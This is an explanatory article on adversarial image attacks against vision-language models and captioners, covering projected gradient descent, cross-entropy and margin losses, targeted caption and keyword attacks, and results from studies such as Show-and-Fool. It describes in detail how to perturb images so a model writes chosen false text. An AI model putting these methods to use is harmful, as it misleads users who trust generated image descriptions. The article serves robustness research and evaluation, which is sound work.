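# Adversarial attacks on the text that vision-language models generate

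## How a vision-language model turns an image into text, and what an attack changes

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and generates text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents, moderate content and help interpret medical scans. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the image so slightly that a person notices little or nothing, but the model generates different text. Researchers first found this effect in image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that work. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 attack and vulnerability studies on language models that take other kinds of input as well as text, 58 of which involve images or video.

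These attacks pose the greatest risk to users who trust a model's description of an image that someone else supplied. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) showed that barely visible changes to an image could make an open model write a caption that contains false news or directs the reader to a malicious website. The image still looks ordinary and the caption is fluent, so the user has little reason to suspect an attack.

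In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps, changing each pixel value by at most 1.6% of the intensity range. The model Qwen3-VL then described a tabby cat lying on the steps.

### From pixels to visual tokens

Qwen3-VL is an open-weight model family from Alibaba, so anyone can download the trained parameters. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-VL* documentation dates the release to 23 September 2025, and researchers were still attacking the models and studying their inner workings in the autumn of 2026. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts: a vision encoder, a small "merger" network and a large language model.

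The software represents the dog photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three colour intensities given as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A preparation step resizes the picture so that both sides are multiples of 32 pixels, then rescales the intensities. For one model in the family, the configuration file hosted by Hugging Face tells the software to divide the intensities by 255, recentre them and cut the picture into 16 × 16 pixel patches. A picture of 896 by 512 pixels gives 56 × 32 = 1,792 patches.

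The vision encoder, a transformer network of the SigLIP-2 design, turns each patch into a vector, which in the 8-billion-parameter version is a list of 1,152 numbers. It also shares information between patches, so the vector for a patch of fur also reflects the ear next to it. The merger then converts each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one vector of 4,096 numbers, the size the language model uses. These merged vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model alongside the text tokens. The example picture yields 448 of them. Each visual token's place in the sequence corresponds to a fixed square of the picture, whatever the picture shows.

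Unlike simpler designs, Qwen3-VL also gives its language model visual tokens from several layers of the encoder. The main set comes from the last layer. Three more sets come from intermediate layers, and the model adds them to the language model's internal state at its first three layers, an arrangement called DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested which tokens decide the answer by taking the main set and the added sets from different versions of one photograph, with a single object recoloured from red to blue. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, recolouring the object only in the main set changed 65–74% of the answers about it, while recolouring it only in the added sets changed none.

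The later entries can also affect the answer, though. In a test with striped shapes on the larger model, conflicting features at the later entries switched 20% of answers when the main entry received a sharp image, and 81% when Du and colleagues mildly blurred that image. A pixel attack disturbs all four sets of tokens together, so the result on clean photographs doesn't show which of them causes the damage.

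### From visual tokens to an answer

The language model now has a single sequence in front of it, made of visual tokens and the tokens of the question. (A text token is a word or piece of a word.) For the next position it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to more than a hundred thousand entries. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

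p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. The loop continues until the model produces a special end token (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*). If the user asks only for the name of the main object in the dog photograph, the loop may run twice, once for "dog" and once for the end token.

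Each token depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a whole answer y₁, …, yₙ, given image x and question q, is a product:

p(y | x, q) = p(y₁ | x, q) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, q) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x, q)

Take the answer "A brown dog" and suppose, with invented numbers, that its three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 and the end token 0.8. The whole answer then has probability 0.216. Products like this shrink fast: fifty tokens at 0.9 each come to about half a percent, although nothing is wrong with the answer. For that reason, and because sums are easier to handle than products, researchers work with the negative logarithm, which adds up one term per token:

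L(y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q)

A low L means the text is likely under the model. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights to lower L on correct answers. An attacker can use L to adjust the image instead.

The output text also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same image and question give the same answer every time, apart from small numerical differences. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary. The Qwen Team used this variation when preparing training data. They drew 16 responses per query, then discarded queries on which every response was wrong and those with a pass rate above 90%. Under sampling, a perturbed image can succeed on one draw and fail on the next, which greedy decoding largely rules out. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding.

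Teacher forcing is the usual way to compute L for a text that the model would not write by itself, such as "a tabby cat" for a picture of a dog. It computes each token's probability given the preceding tokens of a fixed text instead of the model's own output. The software appends the target text to the question and reads the logits at every position in a single pass. This takes little compute, but each probability is conditional on an opening that the model may never produce. If the model's own answer starts with "The", the probability of "cat" after "a tabby" has little bearing on what the user sees.

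If the target token ranks first at every position under teacher forcing, greedy decoding will reproduce the target text. Zhang and colleagues stopped their text-based attack when it met this condition, but they did not count that as a success, partly because they checked it on exact pixel values, and saving the image rounds those values.

### What the attacker may change

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, one small number for each colour value of each pixel. The perturbation budget ε caps the largest of them:

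‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The result must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move by up to four of the 255 steps between black and full intensity, which is the 1.6% of the dog example. At 1/255, each value can move up or down one step or stay the same. Even this small budget leaves an attack a lot of freedom, because the cap applies to each value separately and any number of values can change. A picture of 896 by 512 pixels has about 1.4 million values.

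Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared this measure with two others, the number of altered pixels and the Euclidean distance, and warned that none of the three matches human perception perfectly. ε is therefore a convention, and two perturbations with the same ε may not be equally visible. They also insisted that an attack should count only if it still works after every pixel is rounded to a whole number, since rounding can undo a very fine perturbation.

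In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants to move the output away from what the clean image gives, while in a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular text or meaning chosen in advance. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) give the standard formulation for generated text in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The untargeted attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes the loss L on the correct answer, and the targeted attacker looks for the one that minimizes L on the chosen answer.

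Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel value. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. The attacker can then either query the model many times and learn from the answers, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model (an open model used in place of the target) and hope that it transfers. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access and 16 white-box, with the rest in between or mixed. The terms are not always used in this way, however. Malik and colleagues call one of their settings black-box even though the attacker has the weights and gradients, because the attacker doesn't know what random transformations the user applies to the image first.

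### Projected gradient descent

White-box attackers mostly search for δ with projected gradient descent or some variant of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the standard test for classifiers, and the procedure barely changes for a model that writes text:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
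2. Run the model and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the network to find, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by the same small step in the helpful direction.
5. Pull any value that has left the budget, or the valid range, back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2.

As a formula, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, an attack that raises the loss computes

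xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ)) )

and an attack that lowers it has a minus in place of the plus. An older technique, the fast gradient sign method, spends the whole budget in a single step. It is quicker and weaker, because the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to what happens further out.

Mądry and colleagues thought that an attacker who uses only gradients could not do much better than this. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But their networks classified handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and the search may be harder on a model that writes sentences. Schlarmann and Hein ran a refined version of the method on 100 photographs at ε = 1/255. Ten steps roughly halved the caption-quality score relative to a single step, but after ten steps the targeted attack had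 not produced its chosen caption on any photograph. It succeeded on 12% of the photographs after 100 steps and on 83% after 5,000. A targeted attack that fails may therefore only have needed more steps.

### Two losses from image classification

Projected gradient descent needs a loss to climb or descend, and for classifiers two are standard. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of one label, the same quantity as L for an "answer" one token long. An untargeted attack raises it on the correct label, and a targeted attack lowers it on the desired one. The margin loss skips the probabilities and works on the logits directly. In its untargeted form it is the best wrong score minus the right one:

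margin = max(zᵢ over wrong labels i) − z(right label)

The classifier's answer changes once the margin rises above zero. Carlini and Wagner used the targeted version, which is the highest score among all other labels minus the target's score, and drove it down to zero. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes using the margin instead of cross-entropy as the only difference between their formulation and an earlier attack.

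Consider a classifier with three labels, looking at the dog photograph before and after two different perturbations. The logits are invented.

| Image | Dog | Cat | Horse | Probability of dog | Cross-entropy on dog | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.17 | −2 | dog |
| Perturbation A | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.79 | −0.5 | dog |
| Perturbation B | 3 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.77 | +0.1 | cat |

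A is the slightly better attack as measured by cross-entropy, but it fails because the probability it takes from "dog" is split between two alternatives, and neither becomes more likely than "dog". The margin ranks the two perturbations correctly because it compares "dog" only with the most likely alternative.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the margin loss distorts the image less than cross-entropy. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen target labels, both losses produced an adversarial image every time, but the average Euclidean distortion was 3.47 with the margin loss and 4.35 with cross-entropy. They attributed the gap to the gradients of probability-based losses, which are tiny near the clean image and become very large near the adversarial one, so no fixed weighting between changing the label and staying close to the clean image works throughout. This explanation applies less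 well to projected gradient descent, which sets a hard limit on distortion and uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size.

Either way, the attacker needs a short list of labels, only one of which is correct. A vision-language model has no such list, because it could describe the same image equally well as "a dog", "a brown dog" or "a puppy on some steps".

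## Why a classifier's loss does not carry over to generated text

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can compute cross-entropy or a margin at any single position in the answer. The difficulty is in treating the whole answer as a label.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) points out that, for the image captioners of the time, treating every caption as a class could produce more classes than training images. The margin loss needs the best-scoring wrong label. When the labels are whole answers, there are too many to search, and it is unclear which are wrong because many strings mean the same thing.

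Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied this second problem in text-only language models. "Computer" and "PC" may be equally good answers to a question, but they are different strings, and probability that goes to one is not available to the other. A model can be quite sure of the concept and still give any particular wording a low probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) puts a number on the effect:

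SFC = Σ over listed answers ℓ of [ P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x) ]

Here x is the input and G_ℓ is the set of all strings that mean the same as the listed answer ℓ, including ℓ itself. Both papers are about accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. Suppose the question is "What animal is this?" and the model gives these invented probabilities:

| Image | "dog" | "puppy" | "cat" | All other strings | Cross-entropy on "dog" |
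|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Perturbed | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The loss on "dog" has tripled, and "cat" now beats "dog", so an attacker who compares only those two labels would record a success. But the user reads "puppy", which is still correct. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* also gives a condition under which competition can't change the winner: the unlisted strings together hold less probability than the gap between the top two listed answers. The clean image meets this condition, since the unlisted strings hold 0.30 and the gap is 0.50, but the perturbed image does not, since they hold 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. An untargeted attack on one wording takes probability away from that wording, so it can easily break the condition.

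Word order causes a different problem, because the loss L gives every token's term the same weight. If the correct answer is "A brown dog on some steps", an attack can raise L just by making "A" unlikely. The model may then write "The dog is brown" instead, and the description survives even though the margin at the first position has changed sign. Changing "dog" to "cat" might raise L by the same amount, but every later token depends on that word, so the model may go on to describe a tabby coat. A classifier gives a single output, so an attacker doesn't have to choose which part of it to attack.

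A classifier also answers the same question every time, whereas a vision-language model's correct answer depends on what the user asks. In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked InstructBLIP on 32 photographs with 50 questions each, using a loss on the answer text and a budget of 8/255. On the clean photographs, the model scored 78.0 on the standard measure, which compares its answers with those of ten people. The score fell to 42.4 when the attack used the same 50 questions that the researchers later asked, but only to 62.8 when it used a single random question unrelated to the photograph. Even with 25 random questions, the score fell only to 54.5.

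### The Show-and-Fool test

Chen and colleagues, who called their method Show-and-Fool, tested whether fooling a classifier also fools a text generator. They attacked Show-and-Tell, a Google captioner that long predates today's vision-language models. Its image network, Inception-v3, processes the photograph, and a second network generates the caption from its output.

For the classifier attacks, the researchers chose 800 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that Inception-v3 classified correctly. They assigned each photograph a random wrong label as its target. The true and target labels each had to contain at least one word from Show-and-Tell's vocabulary. Two standard attacks, the margin attack of Carlini and Wagner and a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method, both made the classifier choose the target label on every photograph. The researchers then gave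 the altered photographs to Show-and-Tell and looked for the target in its captions. Their test was lenient and accepted any word from the label, its synonyms or up to five levels of broader terms, so "food" counted as a match for "broccoli".

The caption-level attack used a loss on the words of a chosen caption and was tested on 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection with human-written captions. The target was a caption that Show-and-Tell had generated for another photograph, so the model could certainly produce it. This time the attack succeeded only if the output matched the target word for word.

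| Attack | Photographs | Success criterion | Success rate | Average Euclidean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner on the classifier | 800 | a related word in the caption | 22.4% | 2.87 |
| Repeated gradient sign on the classifier | 800 | a related word in the caption | 34.5% | 15.60 |
| Caption-level loss on the captioner | 1,000 | the exact target caption | 95.8% | 2.21 |

The classifier attacks did much worse, even though they had an easier criterion and larger distortions. Chen and colleagues concluded that attacking a captioner is inherently different from attacking a classifier, and harder.

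That inference needs some care because the targets were not equally easy to reach. A captioner may hardly ever use a target word that is in its vocabulary, whereas every target in the caption-level attack was a sentence the model had already generated. There is also no baseline for how often a broad word like "food" would appear in a caption by chance.

A bigger problem is that the classifier and the captioner may not have shared the same image network. Chen and colleagues describe Inception-v3 as Show-and-Tell's own network, but it was only the starting point. In *Show and Tell*, Google's announcement of the released captioner, Shallue (2016) explains that Google trained the image network further, together with the language part, on human captions. A classifier can identify a dog, grass and a frisbee, Shallue wrote, but a good caption also gives the colour of the grass and how the dog relates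 to the frisbee. The extra training changed the network's weights. Chen and colleagues themselves note that fine-tuning gave Show-and-Tell's image network different parameters from that of another captioner built on Inception-v3.

Chen and colleagues do not state which weights the classifier attacks used. The weights can't be determined from their released code, which downloads a pretrained Show-and-Tell model and documents only the attacks on captions and keywords. But an attack on ImageNet labels needs a layer that scores those labels, and the captioner lacks one. Its language component takes the image network's last hidden layer as input, according to *Show and Tell* (2016), the paper describing the system. Most likely, the attacks ran on the original ImageNet classifier, and the altered photographs had to transfer to the captioner's retrained version of it.

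If so, the low success rates reflect both a loss aimed at the wrong output and imperfect transfer between two sets of weights. The experiment shows that a perfect score against a classifier guarantees little about the caption, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the loss.

### Classifier losses on CLIP-style models

Newer models allow a cleaner test because many of them reuse an existing image encoder without changing its weights. The usual choice is OpenAI's CLIP or one of its variants. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use these encoders frozen. An attack on the encoder therefore targets the same weights that the text generator uses.

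CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained to produce similar vectors for a picture and a sentence that belong together. It generates no text. To use it as a classifier, a researcher writes a sentence such as "a photo of a {class}" for every class and checks which sentence vector lies closest to the image vector:

p(class c | x) = exp(cos(v, t_c)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(v, tₖ)/τ)

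Here v is the image vector, t_c is the vector for the sentence about class c, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ is a scaling constant. This is called zero-shot classification because the researcher needs no training examples for the classes. The formula again uses a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can raise the cross-entropy on the correct class as with any other classifier.

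This is still common practice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, made their attack images this way to test a detector, and *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) does the same to test a defence. Both papers call CLIP a vision-language model, so a robustness figure for "vision-language models" may describe a system that does not generate text.

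Such an attack measures whether the image vector has moved closer to a wrong class sentence than to the right one. It does not measure effects on anything outside the list of classes, such as the colour of the dog, the number of steps or the writing on a sign.

CLIP and LLaVA use different outputs of the image encoder. CLIP compares sentences with a single summary vector for the whole image, which comes from the class token, while LLaVA uses only the vectors for individual patches. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked the two outputs separately by pushing the vectors away from their clean values, without using any labels. At a budget of 2/255, LLaVA-1.5's score on CIDEr, which rewards overlap with human captions, fell from 115.5 to 43.6 when the summary vector was attacked and to 10.8 when the patch vectors were attacked. Accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about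 photographs, fell from 74.5% to 56.0% and 42.9%, respectively.

An attack on the summary vector also affects the patches, but much more weakly. Mei and colleagues also derived a theoretical limit. If the two attacks disturb their respective outputs equally strongly, the summary-vector attack should have at most about a fifth of the patch attack's effect on the language model's input.

### From a fooled encoder to a wrong answer

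Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, ran the experiment that the Show-and-Fool comparison lacked. They attacked only the image encoder, with class sentences as the labels, then gave the altered photographs to full models containing that encoder. The models were asked to name the main object in a word or phrase and to answer questions from VQAv2. In the table, "PGD" is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy at 8/255, and "C&W" is the margin attack of Carlini and Wagner at two strengths. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

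| Model and attack | Encoder as classifier | Model names main object | Model answers questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, clean | 89.2 | 87.5 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, PGD | 31.0 | 48.3 | 64.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, C&W | 44.9 | 80.6 | 76.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, strong C&W | 0.04 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| InstructBLIP, clean | 94.1 | 89.9 | 76.1 |
| InstructBLIP, PGD | 19.1 | 21.1 | 56.3 |
| InstructBLIP, C&W | 51.6 | 37.8 | 73.0 |
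| InstructBLIP, strong C&W | 0.06 | 31.9 | 66.1 |

Under the strong margin attack, LLaVA's image encoder, used as a classifier, got nearly every photograph wrong, but LLaVA itself still named the main object 77% of the time. Different weights can't explain that gap. A likely reason is that the margin attack looks for the smallest change that puts a wrong class in the lead, and Cui and colleagues did not require a larger lead. The image vector therefore ends up just across a boundary between class sentences, which the language model does not use. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the cross-entropy for as long as it runs, so it probably moves the representation much further. The two attacks also limit distortion in different ways, so they were not compared at equal strength. LLaVA's resilience is not a general rule, since the margin attack greatly reduced InstructBLIP's accuracy when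 it had to name the object.

Cui and colleagues adapted the classifier loss to captions by averaging the vectors of each photograph's five human captions and using the averages as labels. To score a model, they had it write a caption and checked whether the nearest human caption in the collection belonged to the same photograph. LLaVA's captions passed this test for 36.6% of the clean photographs and for 13.1% after projected gradient descent. InstructBLIP fell from 37.8% to 1.9%. The margin attack again lowered the scores far less, to 33.0% for LLaVA and 27.4% for InstructBLIP.

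A classifier-style loss can ruin generated text even though it is computed without the language model. However, the attack's success rate against the encoder does not carry over to the text. An attack that fools the encoder on nearly every photograph may ruin the answers or leave them almost intact, depending on the algorithm, the model and the question.

Cui and colleagues argue that an attack's effect depends mostly on the question the model is asked. In one of their examples, LLaVA misdescribed an attacked photograph of a plane and got the plane's colour wrong, but it could still say whether the photograph was taken at sunset. Across the question set, accuracy fell most on "what" questions about objects and their properties and least on questions that begin with "is", "has" or "can". They concluded that the models remain robust when the question is about something other than the attacked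 object.

This is plausible, but the pattern has other possible explanations. Questions that begin with "is" or "can" mostly take a yes or a no, so a model that gets nothing useful from the image can still guess many of them correctly. Some questions can also be answered from their text alone. Cui and colleagues note that this is often true of ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, where LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 68.8% under projected gradient descent.

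Two studies from 2026 follow the same two steps with changes that a person could see. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added simulated wrinkles to 300 photographs, as if they were printed on creased paper, and searched for the wrinkles that most reduced CLIP's confidence in the correct class. CLIP's accuracy fell from 93% to 42%. On the same photographs, LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 78.6 to 54.5 and its share of correct answers from 68% to 45%, with GPT-4 grading the outputs. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) changes the lighting instead and reports that the correctness of answers fell by around 40%. Wrinkles and odd lighting also make a picture harder to read, so part of the damage may have nothing to do with CLIP's classes.

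### When the answer is a single word

All these differences shrink when the answer is very short. If the correct answer is one token, the loss L comes down to

L = −log p(y₁ | x, q) − log p(end | y₁, x, q)

The first term is the classifier's cross-entropy, and the second only affects whether the model stops there. For a yes/no question, only two vocabulary entries matter, and when the right answer is "yes", the margin is the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes". Untargeted and targeted attacks are then the same, because there is only one wrong answer.

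The results for InstructBLIP fit this. Under a projected gradient descent attack, it named the main object correctly 21.1% of the time, close to its encoder's 19.1% accuracy as a classifier. On the broader VQAv2 questions, its accuracy under the same kind of attack was 56.3%.

Researchers often use one formula for both short and long answers. To attack LLaVA-1.5, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the loss L on the most common human answer for questions and on the first human caption for descriptions. This is effectively a classifier attack when the most common answer is "yes", but when the reference is a ten-word caption, it lowers the probability of only one of many possible wordings. The evaluation therefore adds an attack that uses up to five reference texts per example in turn and keeps the output with the worst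 score.

The simplification holds only for one question at a time. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues attacked each photograph with all 50 of its test questions at once, InstructBLIP's score fell from 67.0 to 17.6 on open-ended questions, but only from 94.3 to 71.1 on yes/no questions. For the yes/no questions, a single perturbation had to turn "yes" into "no" in some cases and "no" into "yes" in others.

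## Losses that push the model towards a chosen text

An attacker who picks the text in advance doesn't have to account for every way of wording the correct answer. The attacker only needs to make one string more likely than any other, and that string can be anything the model is able to write, such as one wrong word or a whole false caption. The attacker still has to express this goal as a loss that gradient descent can lower, and researchers have tried several such losses since 2017.

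### The teacher-forced target loss

Call the chosen text y* = y*₁, …, y*ₙ, with the end token as its last element. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes this text as probable as possible:

maximize p(y* | x + δ, q) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

That is the same as minimizing the loss L on the chosen text, computed by teacher forcing:

L(y*) = −Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁, x + δ, q)

Zhang and colleagues also divide the sum by the number of tokens, which makes long and short targets comparable. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) formulates its attack in the same general way and describes projected gradient descent as a widely used method for solving the optimization problem.

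The gradient shows what a step does. At any one position, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token i is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i is the target token, and pᵢ otherwise

A step that lowers the loss therefore pulls the target's logit up with strength 1 − p, where p is the target's probability, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that token's probability. The pull weakens as the target becomes more likely, but it continues even after the target is the most likely token. At p = 0.6, for example, the loss still pulls with strength 0.4, which uses up some of the perturbation's limited capacity that might be needed to change the token at another position.

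### When a lower loss is a worse attack

In this example, an attacker compares two perturbed images for a three-token target. The probabilities are invented and are the same at all three positions. The margin is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the target token's logit, so a negative margin means the target token has the highest logit.

| Image | Target token | Strongest rival | Loss L | Margin per position | Greedy decoding | Chance under sampling |
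|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 2.40 | +0.11 | fails | 9.1% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.75 | −0.29 | writes the target | 6.4% |

Image A has the lower loss, so a search that minimizes L would keep it and discard B. But greedy decoding picks the rival at the first position on A, while on B it produces the whole target every time. B succeeds with a lower target probability because the remaining 0.30 is spread over many weak alternatives. As in the classifier example, ranking by margin correctly puts B ahead of A.

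But if the model samples its tokens, the chance of getting exactly the target is exp(−L) (last column), and A is the better image. So cross-entropy is the right measure for sampling, and the margin for greedy decoding.

The two losses also agree once the loss is low enough. If the sum L is below log 2, about 0.69, every target token has a probability above one half, so no other token can be more likely. An attacker with enough steps and a large budget will usually reach this point with either loss. The choice matters more when the budget is small or the target is long, because the target tokens at some positions may then never reach a probability above one half.

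### The margin loss and a missing normaliser

Chen and colleagues gave their Show-and-Fool attack both losses. Their margin loss for a whole caption is

L_margin = Σₜ max{ −κ, max over k ≠ y*ₜ of zₜ(k) − zₜ(y*ₜ) }

where zₜ(k) is the logit of word k at position t, computed with the target's own earlier words supplied. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target word must be. Once it leads by κ, its term stays at −κ and has no gradient, so the search works only on the words that are still behind. Cross-entropy has no such cut-off.

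One step in their derivation is wrong, although the final formula survives it. The log-probability of a word is its logit minus a normaliser:

log pₜ(i) = zₜ(i) − log Σⱼ exp(zₜ(j))

The normaliser in a caption's probability contains every logit, and all of them change with the image. Chen and colleagues treat it as a constant and conclude that maximizing the caption's probability is the same as maximizing the sum of its logits. But a perturbation that adds 5 to every logit raises the sum by 5 per word and leaves the text unchanged. The margin loss avoids this problem because it subtracts one logit from another at the same position, so the normaliser cancels.

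Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, pointed out the error and measured its effect by attacking the Show-and-Tell captioner with 5,000 target captions. Maximizing the bare logits produced the exact caption 52% of the time, the margin loss 66%, and the full log-likelihood, which for a complete caption is the teacher-forced loss, 71%. The average distortion rose in the same order, from 1.52 to 1.74 to 2.35, so larger perturbations may explain part of the gain. Xu and colleagues also ran the margin loss with a κ of 10,000, the default in the released code. This effectively disabled the cut-off that distinguishes the loss, because logit gaps should never get that large.

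In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, with κ = 1, the two losses succeeded about equally often. Cross-entropy produced the exact caption on 95.4% of the photographs and the margin loss on 95.8%, but cross-entropy needed less distortion (1.86 against 2.21). Chen and colleagues tuned the balance between loss and distortion for each photograph, whereas Xu and colleagues used one balance for all of them, which probably explains most of the gap between 95.8% and 66%.

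Chen and colleagues still recommend the margin loss for testing captioners in general, because they say the softmax has a vanishing gradient. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which does go to zero when p is tiny. But cross-entropy uses the logarithm of the probability, whose derivative is 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when the target is unlikely. So in a targeted attack, the vanishing gradient is a problem for maximizing the raw probability but not for cross-entropy.

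### Asking only for certain words

An attacker may not care about the whole sentence. Chen and colleagues' keyword loss requires the caption to contain given words, K₁ to K_M, at any position:

L_keyword = Σⱼ minₜ max{ −κ, max over k ≠ Kⱼ of zₜ(k) − zₜ(Kⱼ) }

For each keyword, the minimum over t selects the position where that word is closest to having the highest score, and the search improves its relative score there. The model generates the rest of the sentence.

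Teacher forcing needs a fixed text, but this attack doesn't have one. It starts by supplying the caption of the clean photograph, then replaces it after every five steps with a new caption generated from the current image, so the surrounding sentence and the image change together.

Using two or more keywords can cause a problem that Chen and colleagues call keyword collision. For example, the keywords "dog" and "cat" might have the two highest logits at the second position, 5.0 and 4.9. The margin is then −0.1 for "dog" and +0.1 for "cat", so both loss terms look nearly satisfied. But only one word can occupy that position, so the caption will begin "A dog" or "A cat", with no guarantee that the other animal appears later.

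Their remedy is a gate that, whenever one keyword ranks first at a position, replaces the other keywords' terms there with a very large constant. The minimum over positions for those keywords then has to come from elsewhere in the sentence, so the search is pushed to place "cat" at a different position.

With the gate in place, all the target keywords appeared in the caption for 97.1% of photographs when there was one keyword, 97.5% when there were two and 96.0% when there were three. The model captioned one photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee." The keywords came from a caption the model had written for another photograph, so they were words it readily puts together. A set such as "broccoli", "surfing" and "giraffe" might be much harder.

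### Fixing some words and leaving gaps

Xu and colleagues studied a request that lies between a full caption and loose keywords. Some words have to appear at given positions, and the others are free, as in "A _ dog _ on a _". The free words are latent variables, meaning quantities that the attacker doesn't specify and has to reason about. The probability of such a partial caption is a sum over every way of filling the gaps:

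p(fixed words | x + δ) = Σ over fillings h of p(fixed words, h | x + δ)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, three gaps allow 10¹² fillings. Xu and colleagues tried two methods that avoid considering every filling. One is a form of expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first step estimates how likely each word is in each gap, given the current image, and keeps only the top three candidates per gap. The second adjusts the image to raise the average log-probability of the fixed words over those candidates.

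The other method, a structural support vector machine, applies a margin to the whole sentence. It fills the gaps with the model's best guess, finds the strongest competing caption, and adjusts the image to increase the target's lead over it. Show-and-Fool's margin compares words one position at a time, always given the target's earlier words. In the structural method, the model builds the competing caption from its own earlier words, which is closer to how it generates text freely.

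These are the success rates on the captioner Show-Attend-and-Tell. An attack succeeds when every fixed word appears in its exact place. The first word, usually "a", is always fixed but isn't included in the number of fixed words.

| Target | Expectation maximization | Structural margin |
|---|---|---|
| Complete caption | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| One free word | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Two free words | 75.9% | 84.7% |
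| Three free words | 56.0% | 75.3% |
| One fixed word | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| Three fixed words | 89.2% | 70.8% |

Oddly, attacks succeed less often when more words of the target caption are left open. Xu and colleagues explain that uncertainty about the words in a gap spreads to the fixed words after it. That may well be how their algorithms fail, but the task itself is no harder. They made each partial target by deleting words from a complete caption, so an image that produces the complete caption also satisfies the partial one. An attacker who filled the gaps with the deleted words and used the ordinary loss would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Leaving gaps would help more if the attacker didn't already have a sentence that the model readily generates.

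The captioner's design mattered more than the loss. On Show-and-Tell, expectation maximization produced the complete target caption only 44% of the time, and the success rate of individual words fell towards the end of the sentence. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Show-and-Tell receiving the image features only once, before the first word, while Show-Attend-and-Tell receives them again at every word. Today's vision-language models are more like Show-Attend-and-Tell, since the visual tokens stay in the sequence and the language model can use them for every token it writes.

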